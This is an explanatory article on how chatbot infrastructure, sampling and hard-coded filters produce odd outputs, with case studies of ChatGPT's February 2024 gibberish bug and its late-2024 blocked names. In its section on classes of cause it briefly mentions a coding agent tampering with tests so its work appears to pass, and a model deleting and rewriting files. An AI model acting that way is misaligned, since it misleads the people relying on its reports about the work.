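# Chatbot oddities caused by hard-coded filters and infrastructure bugs

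## The parts of a chatbot service that shape its answers

A chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude is a large language model inside a commercial service. The model itself is a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training sets these numbers, and they determine how the model responds to text. The rest of the service is ordinary software, including an app, instructions from the company, programs that divide the work among many chips, and filters that check the result. Users see only the words on the screen, so they can easily attribute all of them to "the AI".

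In February 2024 ChatGPT answered in gibberish for some hours, and late that year it stopped mid-reply whenever it was about to write certain people's names. Such behaviour can come from the model's training or from a fault or filter in the system around it, and a screenshot rarely shows which. The difference matters most to people who work on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their developers and users intend, because odd behaviour is a large part of their evidence about what training has produced. Identifying the cause requires a rough knowledge of what happens between pressing "send" and reading the reply.

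### From the app to the chips

A chatbot's model receives more than the user's question. The company puts a system prompt, with instructions on tone, length and forbidden subjects, before the question. A program around the model, called the harness, then adds the earlier turns of the conversation and the results of any tools, such as a web search. The model has no memory of the chat beyond this text, so it cannot use anything the harness leaves out.

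Faults in these parts of the service look like changes in the chatbot's character. It becomes curt, repeats itself, or loses track of the conversation. In spring 2026 a bug in Claude Code, the coding agent of the AI company Anthropic, kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning, which made Claude seem "forgetful and repetitive", as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* put it. The model's weights had not changed, and developers who used the same models through the API, the interface for building other products on them, were not affected.

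The next step is a translation that few users know about. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account by the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, describes the API as a kind of proxy that turns a developer's request into the stream of tokens the model works on, then parses the tokens that come back. A mistake in either direction would slightly alter the question the model receives or the answer the user sees.

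The service must also decide where to send the request. ChatGPT's GPT-5, released in August 2025, was a family of models behind one name. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* describes a router that assigned each prompt to one of four variants (regular, mini, nano and pro), with an optional "thinking" mode for harder tasks. On launch day part of the router failed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, explained in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the "autoswitcher" had been out of action for much of the day, "and the result was GPT-5 seemed way dumber". He promised in the same post to make it clearer which model was answering. Until then, a user who got a poor answer had little way to tell whether a strong model had done badly or the request had gone to a weaker one.

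The request then reaches a server, which runs the trained model to produce an answer, a step called inference. The hardware can affect the result. Claude runs on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google, and each needs its own low-level code. A bug in the code for one kind will spoil answers for users whose requests go to those chips, while a colleague who asks the same question on another kind gets a good reply. Reports of such a bug therefore contradict one another, and the people who complain can seem to be imagining the problem.

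An overloaded server can produce blank responses. Many ChatGPT users got them for about an hour and a half on 19 February 2025. OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025) attributes them to a misconfigured internal experiment that sent a surge of traffic to the machines that run the models. OpenAI (2024) had reported empty replies from a different bug the previous June. Anyone who had just asked about a sensitive political subject could easily have mistaken a blank response for censorship.

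### How the service picks the next word

The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words that the computer stores as numbers. According to Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, a guide for developers, a token is about four characters, and 100 tokens make 60 to 80 words. During inference, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Separate software, which Willison (2025) describes in another post as "a layer above the LLM", then chooses a token at random according to those probabilities. This step is called sampling. The chosen token joins the text, and the process repeats until the answer ends.

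Three settings control the choice of token. The example here is a model with a vocabulary of only five tokens, continuing the sentence "For breakfast she had". The first column of numbers gives the model's original probabilities, and the others show how various settings change them.

| Token | From the model | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-k of 2 | Top-p of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
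| toast | 40% | 56.1% | 30.0% | 57.1% | 42.1% |
| eggs | 30% | 31.6% | 26.0% | 42.9% | 31.6% |
| cereal | 15% | 7.9% | 18.4% | 0 | 15.8% |
| soup | 10% | 3.5% | 15.0% | 0 | 10.5% |
| gravel | 5% | 0.9% | 10.6% | 0 | 0 |

Temperature sets how random the choice is. The model really produces a raw score *l* for each token, and the tutorial chapter *Sampling* gives the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities at temperature *T*:

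$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{l_j/T}}$$

This is equivalent to raising each of the original probabilities to the power 1/*T* and rescaling so that they add up to one. At a temperature of 0.5, that means squaring them. Toast goes from 0.40 to 0.16, the five squares add up to 0.285, and dividing 0.16 by 0.285 gives toast a new probability of 56.1%. Low temperatures make the likeliest token even more likely, while at a temperature of 2, gravel has more than a 10% chance. A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so the software takes the likeliest token every time.

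Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens and discards the rest. Top-p keeps tokens in order of likelihood, starting with the most likely, until their total probability reaches p. With p at 0.9, toast, eggs and cereal reach only 85%, so top-p also keeps soup but discards gravel. The two rules can give different results when one token is much more likely than the others. If toast had a probability of 92%, top-p would keep only toast, while a top-k of 2 would also keep the second most likely token. In real services, the cut can be very light. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) gives 0.99 or 0.999 as typical values of p for Claude, which remove little more than the long tail of absurd tokens.

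The order of these operations also affects what a user may read, even when the model and its probabilities are the same. Gemini applies top-k first, then top-p, then temperature, according to Google documentation quoted in a reply in the forum thread *Vertex AI Gemini Model's configuration parameters*. In that order, a top-p of 0.9 removes gravel, and the temperature setting can't bring it back. If a temperature of 2 is applied first, the four likelier tokens add up to only 89.4%, just short of the 90% threshold, so gravel remains.

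If a sampling fault made the software drop the top token in the table, the sentence would continue with "eggs" or "cereal". The result would be good English but slightly off, and errors like this leave users saying the model has got worse without being able to say how. A fault that gave "gravel" a high probability would be obvious. In a real chatbot, the equivalent might be a Thai character in the middle of an English sentence. Anthropic's servers had both kinds of fault in August 2025.

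Setting the temperature to zero does not fully remove chance from a chatbot's answers. Google Cloud describes responses at that setting as only "mostly deterministic". Horace He tested the remaining variation for *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post for the AI company Thinking Machines. He asked an open Qwen model to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City", and the answers diverged further after that.

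The cause is rounding. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, a computer evaluates (10²⁰ + 0.1) − 10²⁰ as 0, but (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 0.1 as 0.1. Servers process many people's requests together in batches, and the size of the batch affects how the software splits up its sums. Other people's requests can therefore slightly change the model's scores, and occasionally change which token scores highest. When He replaced the relevant code with versions that add in the same order for every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The fixed-order code was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of work that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two fixed-order versions.

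A different answer on the second try is therefore not evidence of a fault or of anything in the model's weights. A service with hundreds of millions of users will also produce some very improbable answers every day even when nothing is broken, and those are the ones people post.

Outsiders have also lost some of their control over this step. The OpenAI forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* includes an error message saying that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Google Cloud's page *Gemini 3.6 Flash* says the model ignores custom values for temperature, top-k and top-p. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) say that sending those settings to Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, can return an error. People outside the company can't lower the randomness on such models to check whether an oddity persists.

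### Filters and the screen

Other software may check the answer before or while it reaches the user. The simplest check is a hard-coded filter, a fixed rule that blocks or replaces text when, for example, a listed name appears. Many services also use classifiers, separate models trained to recognise forbidden content. Because a classifier has its own weights, what it blocks reveals little about what the chatbot has learned.

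To a user, a filter typically looks like an answer that stops partway. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes three ways a request to Claude can fail. A classifier can cut the answer off, in which case the developer receives the fragment with a "refusal" label. An input check can reject the request with an error code before the model runs. The model can also decline in ordinary sentences, and only this kind of refusal comes from its weights. Developers can easily tell the three apart, but an app may well show users much the same apology for all of them. After a classifier cuts off an answer, requests will continue to be refused until the developer's program removes the offending turn or clears the conversation, which can look like stubbornness. Anthropic also suggests that developers automatically retry refused requests on another Claude model, in which case the user sees that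 model's reply instead of a refusal.

Classifiers make mistakes, too. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* says that filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons will sometimes block legitimate requests. These classifiers are separate from the model, so products with the same capabilities can have different ones. Claude Mythos 5.1, open only to approved customers, has the same capabilities as the public Claude Fable 5.1, and Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* lists the safety classifiers as one of the few differences between them.

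The last step is the display. Models that work as agents often write short progress notes between tool calls. With Claude Opus 5.5, these notes arrive in a part of the response whose text is empty by default. An app that used to show them therefore "goes quiet between tool calls", according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, until its developer changes the setting. A user might think the new model had become secretive.

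### Three classes of cause

Everything described so far, apart from the probabilities themselves and the model's own refusals, can go wrong without any change to the model's weights. These causes outside the weights include infrastructure bugs (faults in the software or hardware that runs the model), hard-coded filters, and deliberate decisions that turn out badly, such as an ill-judged line in a system prompt.

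A learned quirk is an odd habit that a model picked up in training. Anthropic describes Claude Opus 4.7's tendency to be verbose as a "behavioral quirk" of this sort. OpenAI's Codex team found another while looking for bugs. After failing to edit a file, their model sometimes deleted it and wrote it again, which is risky if something interrupts the work halfway. The team's main remedy was to improve future models, since the problem didn't come from a broken server.

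An alignment failure is a learned disposition to pursue or favour something that the developers and users did not intend. A clear example would be a coding agent that had learned to tamper with tests so that its work appeared to pass. Some learned quirks are also alignment failures, but many are not, and the line is partly a matter of judgement. Long-windedness, for instance, is a nuisance that hardly anyone would call a goal. Companies do try to measure quirks and alignment failures separately. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.7*, the announcement of that wordy model, reports that it scored modestly better than its predecessor on misaligned behaviour in an automated audit.

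Mistaking a bug for misalignment, or the reverse, does harm. If observers take a bug for misalignment, they will look for its cause in the training process when the cause is a configuration file, and retraining will not fix it. Worse, people will cite the case as an example of AI gone wrong. When the company explains a week later that a server was misconfigured, they will look foolish, and others will take the next warning less seriously. A researcher who tests a model through a company's service is also testing the router, the sampler and the filters, and may publish a finding that attributes to the weights a behavior that one of these caused.

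The opposite mistake, blaming a glitch for behavior that comes from the model itself, is probably more dangerous because it is comfortable. Real bugs are common enough that a glitch is always a plausible explanation, and the company has reasons to prefer it. Some incidents also have causes of both kinds, so a real glitch may be only part of the explanation. A new filter or an extra line in the system prompt can then remove the symptom from the app within hours, while the disposition remains in the model's weights. After everyone believes the problem was fixed, the behavior can reappear in a situation the filter doesn't cover, or for developers who use the model through the API without the company's prompt.

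## ChatGPT's gibberish, February 2024

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began giving some users answers that started sensibly and turned into nonsense. While the problem lasted, people suggested various causes, including a fault in the model's weights, and some said the model had gone mad. OpenAI later traced the problem to a bug in the software that runs the model.

### What users saw

A thread on OpenAI's forum, *Weird chatgpt bug, typing words without any sense*, preserves one of these answers at length. A user had asked GPT-4, then the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, whether sheer curtains could go on top of blackout curtains. The first two paragraphs are ordinary decorating advice. The third mentions "window topography", the grammar soon breaks down, and the answer ends in a long run of cheerful fragments. The user then asked ChatGPT to find where the answer had gone wrong, but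 the reply had to come through the same faulty software and was also gibberish.

The nonsense varied from user to user. *ChatGPT has meltdown and starts sending alarming messages to users* (Griffin, 2024) quotes a reply to the question "What is a computer?" that included "a mouse of science, an easy draw of a sad few". Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT Has Been Losing Its Mind* (2024) reports that an architect received a mixture of Spanish and English, with invented words such as "clicklies". Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) describes a jazz recommendation that ended by repeating "Happy listening" more than a dozen times.

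OpenAI did not explain the gradual decline, but it probably happened because the model continues whatever text is already there. A few wrong words at the start leave it with a slightly strange passage to extend, and further errors make the passage stranger.

Digital Trends thought the fault was related to GPT-4 and found that some people could use ChatGPT without trouble. One forum user got nonsense again within four prompts of starting a new conversation, then got normal answers in another. Perhaps only some servers were faulty, but OpenAI might also have fixed the fault in the meantime.

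### The status page

OpenAI's status page, *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024), lists times without a time zone. Comparing them with a copy of one notice in the forum thread, which gives the original Pacific time, shows that they are in UTC.

| Time (UTC) | Pacific time | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Feb, 23:40 | 3:40 p.m. | OpenAI is investigating reports of unexpected responses |
| 20 Feb, 23:47 | 3:47 p.m. | It has identified the issue and is fixing it |
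| 21 Feb, 00:59 | 4:59 p.m. (20 Feb) | It is monitoring the situation |
| 21 Feb, 16:14 (page now shows 07:14) | 8:14 a.m. | ChatGPT is operating normally |
| 22 Feb, 01:02 | 5:02 p.m. (21 Feb) | OpenAI publishes its explanation |

OpenAI claimed to have identified the issue only seven minutes after its first notice. The diagnosis may have taken longer than that, since users had started complaining before the notice and engineers may already have been working on the problem. It may also have been easy. If a chatbot's answers turn to nonsense on the same day the company changes its software, the change is the first thing to suspect.

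It is uncertain when OpenAI declared ChatGPT normal. The page now shows 07:14, but Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Went Berserk, Giving Nonsensical Responses All Night* gave the time that week as 11:14 a.m. Eastern, or 16:14 UTC. Inquirer Technology's *ChatGPT cranks out gibberish for hours* (2024), a report by the news agency AFP, said more than 16 hours passed before the declaration, which fits Gizmodo's time but not the page's. Neither time shows when the last user stopped getting nonsense.

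### What people guessed

OpenAI published its explanation 25 hours after announcing that it had identified the issue. When AFP and Popular Science asked questions in the meantime, the company referred them to its status page, which gave no cause at the time.

Many users described the fault as a mental breakdown. The Daily Beast's *OpenAI's ChatGPT Went Completely Off the Rails for Hours* quotes people who thought the chatbot had "lost its mind" or gone "temporarily insane". Jeffrey, in *Forget hallucinations, ChatGPT has developed full blown dementia*, collected theories that it was becoming sentient or that the incident was a hoax involving OpenAI. He guessed that the cause was a misplaced comma in the code. One user who wanted help with programming got a rambling answer containing the words "Let's keep the line as if AI in the room", and found it frightening at two in the morning. Nothing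 else in the answer gave the phrase a meaning, and a long enough stretch of random phrases will contain one that sounds sinister.

Gary Marcus, a New York University professor and prominent critic of the technology, ran a poll on the cause. Most respondents blamed "corrupted weights", while others suspected hackers or hardware. Marcus declined to guess. In *ChatGPT has gone berserk*, he wrote that nobody outside the company knew the cause, and called for systems that are easier to understand and debug.

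Another popular theory was that OpenAI had set the temperature too high. This was a good guess, because a high temperature can produce both rambling and invented words, but it doesn't explain the repeated "Happy listening" as well. Once a phrase has appeared ten times, the most likely continuation is usually the same phrase again. A high temperature makes that continuation less likely, so it should break up loops more often than it creates them. Anyone could have noticed this that day, although it doesn't disprove the theory.

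The other theories could not be ruled out until OpenAI explained the bug. A hoax or a hack would not explain a bug that OpenAI says it introduced itself. Corrupted weights would not explain a fault that appeared only on certain arrangements of chips, since the same model presumably gave normal answers on the rest. The people who blamed hardware were partly right, because the bug was in the software but appeared only on some hardware. These conclusions depend on OpenAI's account, which outsiders could not check because they could not inspect the servers.

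### OpenAI's explanation

In a seven-sentence postmortem, OpenAI (2024) wrote that "an optimization to the user experience" introduced the bug on 20 February. The company did not say what it had optimised, though faster replies are an obvious possibility. Because of the bug, "inference kernels produced incorrect results when used in certain GPU configurations", and the model "chose slightly wrong numbers", meaning the numbers that stand for tokens.

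A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. A kernel is a small program that runs on a GPU, and an inference kernel does part of the arithmetic for a model's answers. The *CUDA C++ Programming Guide*, a manual for NVIDIA chips, gives the example of adding two lists of numbers. The GPU starts one thread (a separate strand of work) for each pair, and each thread does a single addition. Programmers decide how to divide the threads into blocks, and TU Berlin's *CUDA Programming Model (Conceptual)* notes that this choice affects speed. Anyone trying to make a chatbot faster therefore has reason to adjust its kernels.

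Kernels can also go wrong without any warning. Suppose a kernel has to do 1,000 additions in blocks of 256. It needs four blocks, but if the code rounds down when it divides, the GPU starts only three. These do 768 of the additions, and the last 232 places in the result hold whatever was already in memory. The program continues without reporting an error. With 1,024 additions the same code works, because four blocks fit exactly. Spreading a model over a different number of GPUs can change the length of the lists each one handles, so a bug like this could affect one configuration and not another. This example is only an illustration, and OpenAI has not said what went wrong in its kernels.

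The final choice of a token is itself a piece of arithmetic. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the method that most modern serving software uses:

$$t = \arg\max_i \left(\ell_i + T z_i\right)$$

For each token *i*, the software multiplies a random number *z* by the temperature *T* and adds the result to the token's raw score ℓ. It then picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a distribution that gives each token exactly the right chance of being picked at that temperature. The output, *t*, is a number giving the winning token's position in the vocabulary. A kernel that adds incorrectly, skips part of the list or returns the wrong position will produce the wrong number, and the service will print the corresponding word.

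### Three faults that look alike

OpenAI has not published the faulty code, so the following example is hypothetical. A model with a vocabulary of five numbered tokens is continuing the sentence "I take my coffee with". The table gives each word's chance of appearing on the screen.

| Number | Token | Working normally | Wrong token numbers | Wrong probabilities | Temperature of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
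| 1 | milk | 50% | 16% | 31.8% | 36.7% |
| 2 | of | 1% | 50% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| 3 | sugar | 30% | 1% | 19.1% | 28.4% |
| 4 | carpet | 3% | 30% | 38.3% | 9.0% |
| 5 | cream | 16% | 3% | 10.2% | 20.7% |

In the case of wrong token numbers, the model's probabilities are correct and the software chooses correctly, but a fault then adds one to the chosen token's number (and turns 5 into 1). When the software chooses token 1, "milk", the screen shows token 2, "of", giving "I take my coffee with of". Half of all answers will begin that way. An error of one can change the meaning greatly because neighbouring numbers in a vocabulary need not belong to related words.

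With wrong probabilities, the error occurs before the software chooses a word, and the choosing step itself works correctly. In this example, a kernel makes the raw score for "carpet" three points too high, which multiplies its weight by *e*³, or about 20. After the software rescales the probabilities to add up to one, "carpet" has risen from 3% to 38.3% and become the most likely word.

Setting the temperature too high doesn't introduce a mistake into the scores or the choice of word. Carpet appears three times as often as it should, but the words keep the same ranking by likelihood, so no temperature can make carpet more likely than milk.

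A single answer of "I take my coffee with carpet" could come from any of the three, or from a system that is working normally and gives "carpet" a 3% chance. Telling them apart requires asking the same question many times and comparing the counts with those from a healthy copy of the model. OpenAI could do that in February 2024, but its users had no healthy copy of GPT-4 of their own.

OpenAI's phrase "slightly wrong numbers" sounds most like the first fault. Gizmodo took it to mean the second, and wrote that the bug was in the step where the model chooses probabilities. The samples partly support Gizmodo's reading. "A mouse of science" is nonsense, but it has nouns where nouns belong, whereas a fault that shifted every token number would have wrecked the grammar, as in "with of". Either the fault affected only some of the choices, or it favoured words that were already plausible choices.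 An error in the scores would also lead to wrong token numbers, so OpenAI may have been describing the second fault in everyday language. The invented words don't show which fault occurred, because tokens are often fragments of words, and any of the three faults can join fragments that don't belong together.

### What the postmortem leaves out

OpenAI did not say how many people received nonsense. Press reports give only hints. Gizmodo, for example, mentioned one affected customer of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations. OpenAI also did not identify the hardware beyond "certain GPU configurations", or say whether its fix corrected the new code or restored the old. Anthropic's account of Claude's August 2025 sampling fault was much more detailed.

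The most important omission is why testing missed the bug. OpenAI may have tested the change only on configurations where it worked, or its tests may have looked for crashes, and these kernels did not crash. Research on similar software makes both plausible. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) classified 929 bugs in five widely used programs for running language models, and more than 35% showed up as something other than a crash. In 102 cases the program produced wrong tokens, and the most common signs were garbled characters, meaningless text, inconsistent answers, abnormal length and repetition. ChatGPT's users had reported several of these. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites a separate analysis of two popular packages, in which most bugs had escaped the existing tests, often because the test cases were inadequate.

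ChatGPT's bug was obvious, but others are harder to notice. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 70 bugs that made answers worse without any error message in two open-source serving programs. It traces 24.5% of the causes to kernels and similar low-level code. The paper also discusses a mistake in how the software handled the model's attention to earlier text, which cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model on a standard test by nearly 30%. The model's answers still looked reasonable, and developers spent months pursuing the wrong explanations. In one sample, the faulty software calculated the price of a sandwich order as $100, while a trusted version of the same model calculated $29.

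In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues proposed a check that also relies on comparison with a trusted version. It reruns an answer on a trusted system with the same random numbers. Over 98% of the tokens should match exactly, so a lower match rate would indicate a faulty server. The method could detect a crudely compressed copy of a model within 300 tokens, or a few paragraphs. OpenAI has not said whether it had any comparable check in February 2024.

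On 14 August 2026 OpenAI reported a similar problem, in which some requests to its GPT-5.6 Terra model were returning malformed responses or "unexpected content". It lasted about ten hours. The notice, as copied in IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), gives no cause.

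## The names ChatGPT would not write, late 2024

In the last days of November 2024, users found that ChatGPT could not write the name "David Mayer". It would begin a normal answer, stop at the name and show an error message. Users soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. The cause was almost certainly a hard-coded filter in the ChatGPT app, though it is much less certain why OpenAI listed each name.

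### From Brian Hood to David Mayer

The oldest known case is Brian Hood, the mayor of a rural district northwest of Melbourne. In 2005 he was chief financial officer of a banknote printer owned by Australia's central bank. He discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials, and he reported it. ChatGPT wrongly described him as one of the culprits. *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (Reuters, April 2023) reported that he might sue OpenAI if it did not correct the claim that he had served time in prison. Hood later told The Courier, a local newspaper, that the answers were five or six paragraphs long and mixed correct names, dates and places with an invented 30 months in jail.

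Sources disagree about how the dispute ended. Benj Edwards of the technology site Ars Technica dates the settlement to April 2023. *OpenAI settles with Australian whistleblower in first chatbot defamation case* (Panichi, 2024) reported in February 2024 that OpenAI had "quietly settled" and that Hood's lawyer had confirmed its agreement to remove the false content. Hood told The Courier that he dropped the case because a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars. By his account, OpenAI ignored his lawyers' first letter and later pointed them to a small disclaimer on its website. In the meantime, it corrected the newer version of ChatGPT and made the older one return an error when asked about his past. *Test case tanks* (Wilding, 2024) adds that Hood would have had trouble proving that many people had seen the false claim. OpenAI may well have changed ChatGPT in spring 2023 while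 the threat of a lawsuit remained until February 2024, which would explain some of the disagreement.

*The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names*, from the technology blog Techdirt, mentions a reader who noticed about a month after Hood's threat that ChatGPT gave an error on Hood's name. Ars Technica came across the same error in mid-2023. It attracted little attention until 26 November 2024, when a Reddit post asked about "David Mayer". The question spread across social media over the following weekend. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* counted five threads about it on a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories.

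OpenAI lifted the block on "David Mayer" within days. Techdirt found it gone on Monday 2 December, and The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* describes the problem as resolved by Tuesday 3 December. Entrepreneur's own test confirmed that the other five names still produced errors. On 16 December, Turley (2024) complained in *Ghosted by ChatGPT* that people looking him up had been getting an error for more than a year. He added that ChatGPT reportedly still would not say "David Mayer", although OpenAI had lifted that block two weeks earlier.

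It is unclear whether any of the five names stayed blocked in 2025 or 2026. OpenAI unblocked "David Mayer" without an announcement, and it could have done the same for the others.

### Evidence for a filter

The block on these names was much cruder than a model's own refusal, whose wording usually varies with the question. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The Mystery of Why ChatGPT Couldn't Say the Name 'David Mayer'* (2024), ChatGPT stopped partway through answering "Who is David Mayer?", deleted the text already on the screen and showed the message "I'm unable to produce a response." The same message appeared for the two law professors, Turley and Zittrain. In 404 Media's tests, typing one of the names anywhere in a message, even in the middle of a conversation, caused the error and ended the chat.

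Where the answers stopped also suggests that a filter was blocking the names. Zittrain, who teaches at Harvard, wrote in The Atlantic in December 2024 that ChatGPT sometimes halted mid-sentence and sometimes mid-word, a few letters into his name. A model trained to avoid his name would probably not have started writing it, but a filter that checks text as it streams to the screen could easily let a few letters through before it acts.

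The New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI is an unlikely reason for the blocks. The suit cites work by both Turley and Zittrain, but it cites thousands of authors, and ChatGPT answered normally when 404 Media entered the names of various others. The model probably wasn't avoiding law professors or critics of AI in general either, since the error appeared only for a few exact names.

Willison (2024), briefly summarizing Edwards's reporting in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, says the names caused trouble in the consumer ChatGPT apps but not in the API. This is the best evidence that the block was outside the model's weights, since a refusal in the weights would normally appear in both places.

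OpenAI then confirmed that a separate tool had blocked at least one of the names, "David Mayer". It said that one of its tools had "mistakenly flagged this name and prevented it from appearing in responses", and that it had fixed the fault. Its spokesman Metin Parlak also said there may be cases where ChatGPT "does not provide certain information about people to protect their privacy". Together, the statements suggest that OpenAI had a tool for hiding names on purpose and that the tool had blocked this one by accident. OpenAI did not say which David Mayer was involved, if any, or whether a person or a program had flagged the name. It did not call the other five blocks mistakes, and it left them in place, so they were presumably deliberate.

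Several people asked ChatGPT why it would not write the names. It replied "I'm not sure what happened there!" to The New York Times, as reported in *Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*, and added that it could normally mention any name. When The Independent asked, ChatGPT gave "privacy concerns, data biases, and incomplete datasets" as the reasons. These answers are not evidence of the cause, because nothing suggests that the model had any information about the filter. A model asked to explain such a fault will produce a plausible explanation, just as ChatGPT produced a plausible biography of Brian Hood.

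Even careful summaries of the incident sometimes confuse the filter with training. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, attributes the errors to hard-coded filters but then calls them "likely related to post-training interventions". Unlike adding a name to a filter, post-training (the later part of a model's training) changes the model's weights.

### Theories about "David Mayer"

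Turley and Hood had both complained publicly about ChatGPT, so people could guess why their names were blocked. Most of the theories were about "David Mayer", a name not linked to any such complaint.

The most popular theory was that the filter protected David Mayer de Rothschild, a member of the banking family that has long been a target of antisemitic conspiracy theories. He told the Guardian that he had not asked OpenAI to remove his name. The Wall Street Journal also points out that ChatGPT answered questions about "David de Rothschild". This is limited evidence against the theory, because a filter that matches the exact words "David Mayer" would let that name through no matter whom it was meant to protect. Still, anyone who wanted to hide him would surely have listed the name most people use for him. His denial and OpenAI's reference to a mistake leave little reason to believe the theory.

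Another theory involved a real case of mistaken identity. A Chechen militant on a terrorism watch list had once used "David Mayer" as an alias. This caused problems for an American-born theatre historian of that name, who lived in Manchester, until his death in 2023 at the age of 94. His family told The New York Times that the confusion had disrupted his travel, frozen his payments and blocked his academic correspondence. OpenAI's tool may have drawn on a similar list, or the historian may have asked OpenAI to remove his data. Both explanations fit the facts, but there is no direct evidence for either, and OpenAI would not say whether his troubles were connected to the block. The watch list would also explain only this one name, since none of the other five men had any known connection with terrorism.

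Some technically minded users suspected a glitch token, a token that rarely appeared in a model's training data. Developers normally choose a model's vocabulary before training, by finding the strings of letters that occur most often in a large collection of text. If they then train the model on a different collection, a string that was common in the first may be almost absent from the second. The string has its own token, but training has hardly adjusted the numbers that represent it, so the model's response to it can be bizarre. In early 2023 the researchers Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described many such tokens in OpenAI's models, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username. When they asked a model to repeat it, the model answered "distribute".

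The theory that "David Mayer" was a glitch token, meaning an undertrained one, was the only popular explanation that located the cause in the model's weights, and it is wrong for several reasons. "David" and "Mayer" are both common in any large collection of text, and the full name would normally be split into at least two tokens. Glitch tokens make a model write strange words, but the blocked names made the app show a fixed error message. A fault in the weights would also have appeared in the API, and this one did not. Finally, OpenAI could hardly have repaired an undertrained token over a weekend, whereas it could have removed a name from a list in moments.

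The last theory was that the names were blocked because of requests to delete data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. It gives people a "right to be forgotten", under which they can ask companies to erase their personal data. The theory fits Guido Scorza, one of the six, very well. Scorza, an Italian data protection lawyer, had explained on X in 2023 how to use the law to make OpenAI delete the data that ChatGPT had on him. But the theory does not explain the whole list well. Hood's complaint was about defamation, Turley never mentioned a deletion request in his accounts of the affair, and Zittrain said he had not asked for anything.

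### Why OpenAI listed each name

| Name | Who he is | Known background | Likely reason for the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian Hood | Australian mayor | Threatened to sue over an invented prison term | His complaint |
| Jonathan Turley | Law professor in Washington | Wrote about an invented harassment claim | The false claim or the publicity |
| Jonathan Zittrain | Law professor at Harvard | Made no complaint | Inventions that OpenAI found in a spot check |
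| Guido Scorza | Italian data-protection lawyer | Publicised a deletion request | The request |
| David Faber | Probably the presenter on the business channel CNBC | None | Unknown |
| David Mayer | Any of many people | None | A mistake, according to OpenAI |

Only the entries for Zittrain and Mayer are based on OpenAI's statements about those names. The others are inferred from public events, though the inference is strong in Hood's case.

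In 2023 Eugene Volokh, a law professor like Turley, asked ChatGPT for at least five examples of sexual harassment by professors at American law schools, with quotations from newspapers. In one example, ChatGPT said that Turley had harassed a student on a trip to Alaska while he taught at Georgetown University. Turley (2023) explained that he had never taught there and that the Washington Post article ChatGPT quoted did not exist. He did not sue. He told 404 Media that OpenAI had never contacted him and that he did not know why his name caused an error. The false story may explain the block, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.

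Zittrain's article is the best source on the list as a whole, because he asked people he knew at OpenAI. They told him that ChatGPT treated only a tiny number of names this way, some because of privacy requests and some because the model repeatedly output false claims about the person. The abrupt cut-off came from a patch that OpenAI made in early 2023 and had left largely unchanged since. His own name was apparently there because the company had spot-checked a few professors around that time and disliked the false claims ChatGPT output about him. No outsider could have guessed this reason from his public record, and the same may well be true of the reason for David Faber's inclusion.

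Before Zittrain's article appeared, two journalists had disagreed about whether the cause was known. Edwards wrote in his Ars Technica headline that certain names stopped ChatGPT "and we know why". Mike Masnick of Techdirt replied that Edwards "falsely claims" to know why and had little beyond the speculation already online. In the comments under Masnick's article, Edwards answered that the names were in a hard-coded filter dating from April 2023, after the settlement with Hood, and that its purpose was to stop ChatGPT from making up false information about people. He added that OpenAI read his articles and had not disputed this.

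Masnick and Edwards disagreed less than it seems. Masnick's article treats the blocks as hard-coded, so he accepted the mechanism. He objected that nobody could show why most of the individual names were on the list, and he was right. OpenAI's failure to contradict a journalist's claims is weak support for them, since the company had refused to discuss individual cases with anyone. Zittrain's account later supported Edwards on the approximate date and on the purpose of at least some of the blocks. It also showed that Edwards's explanation was incomplete, because other names were blocked for privacy reasons.

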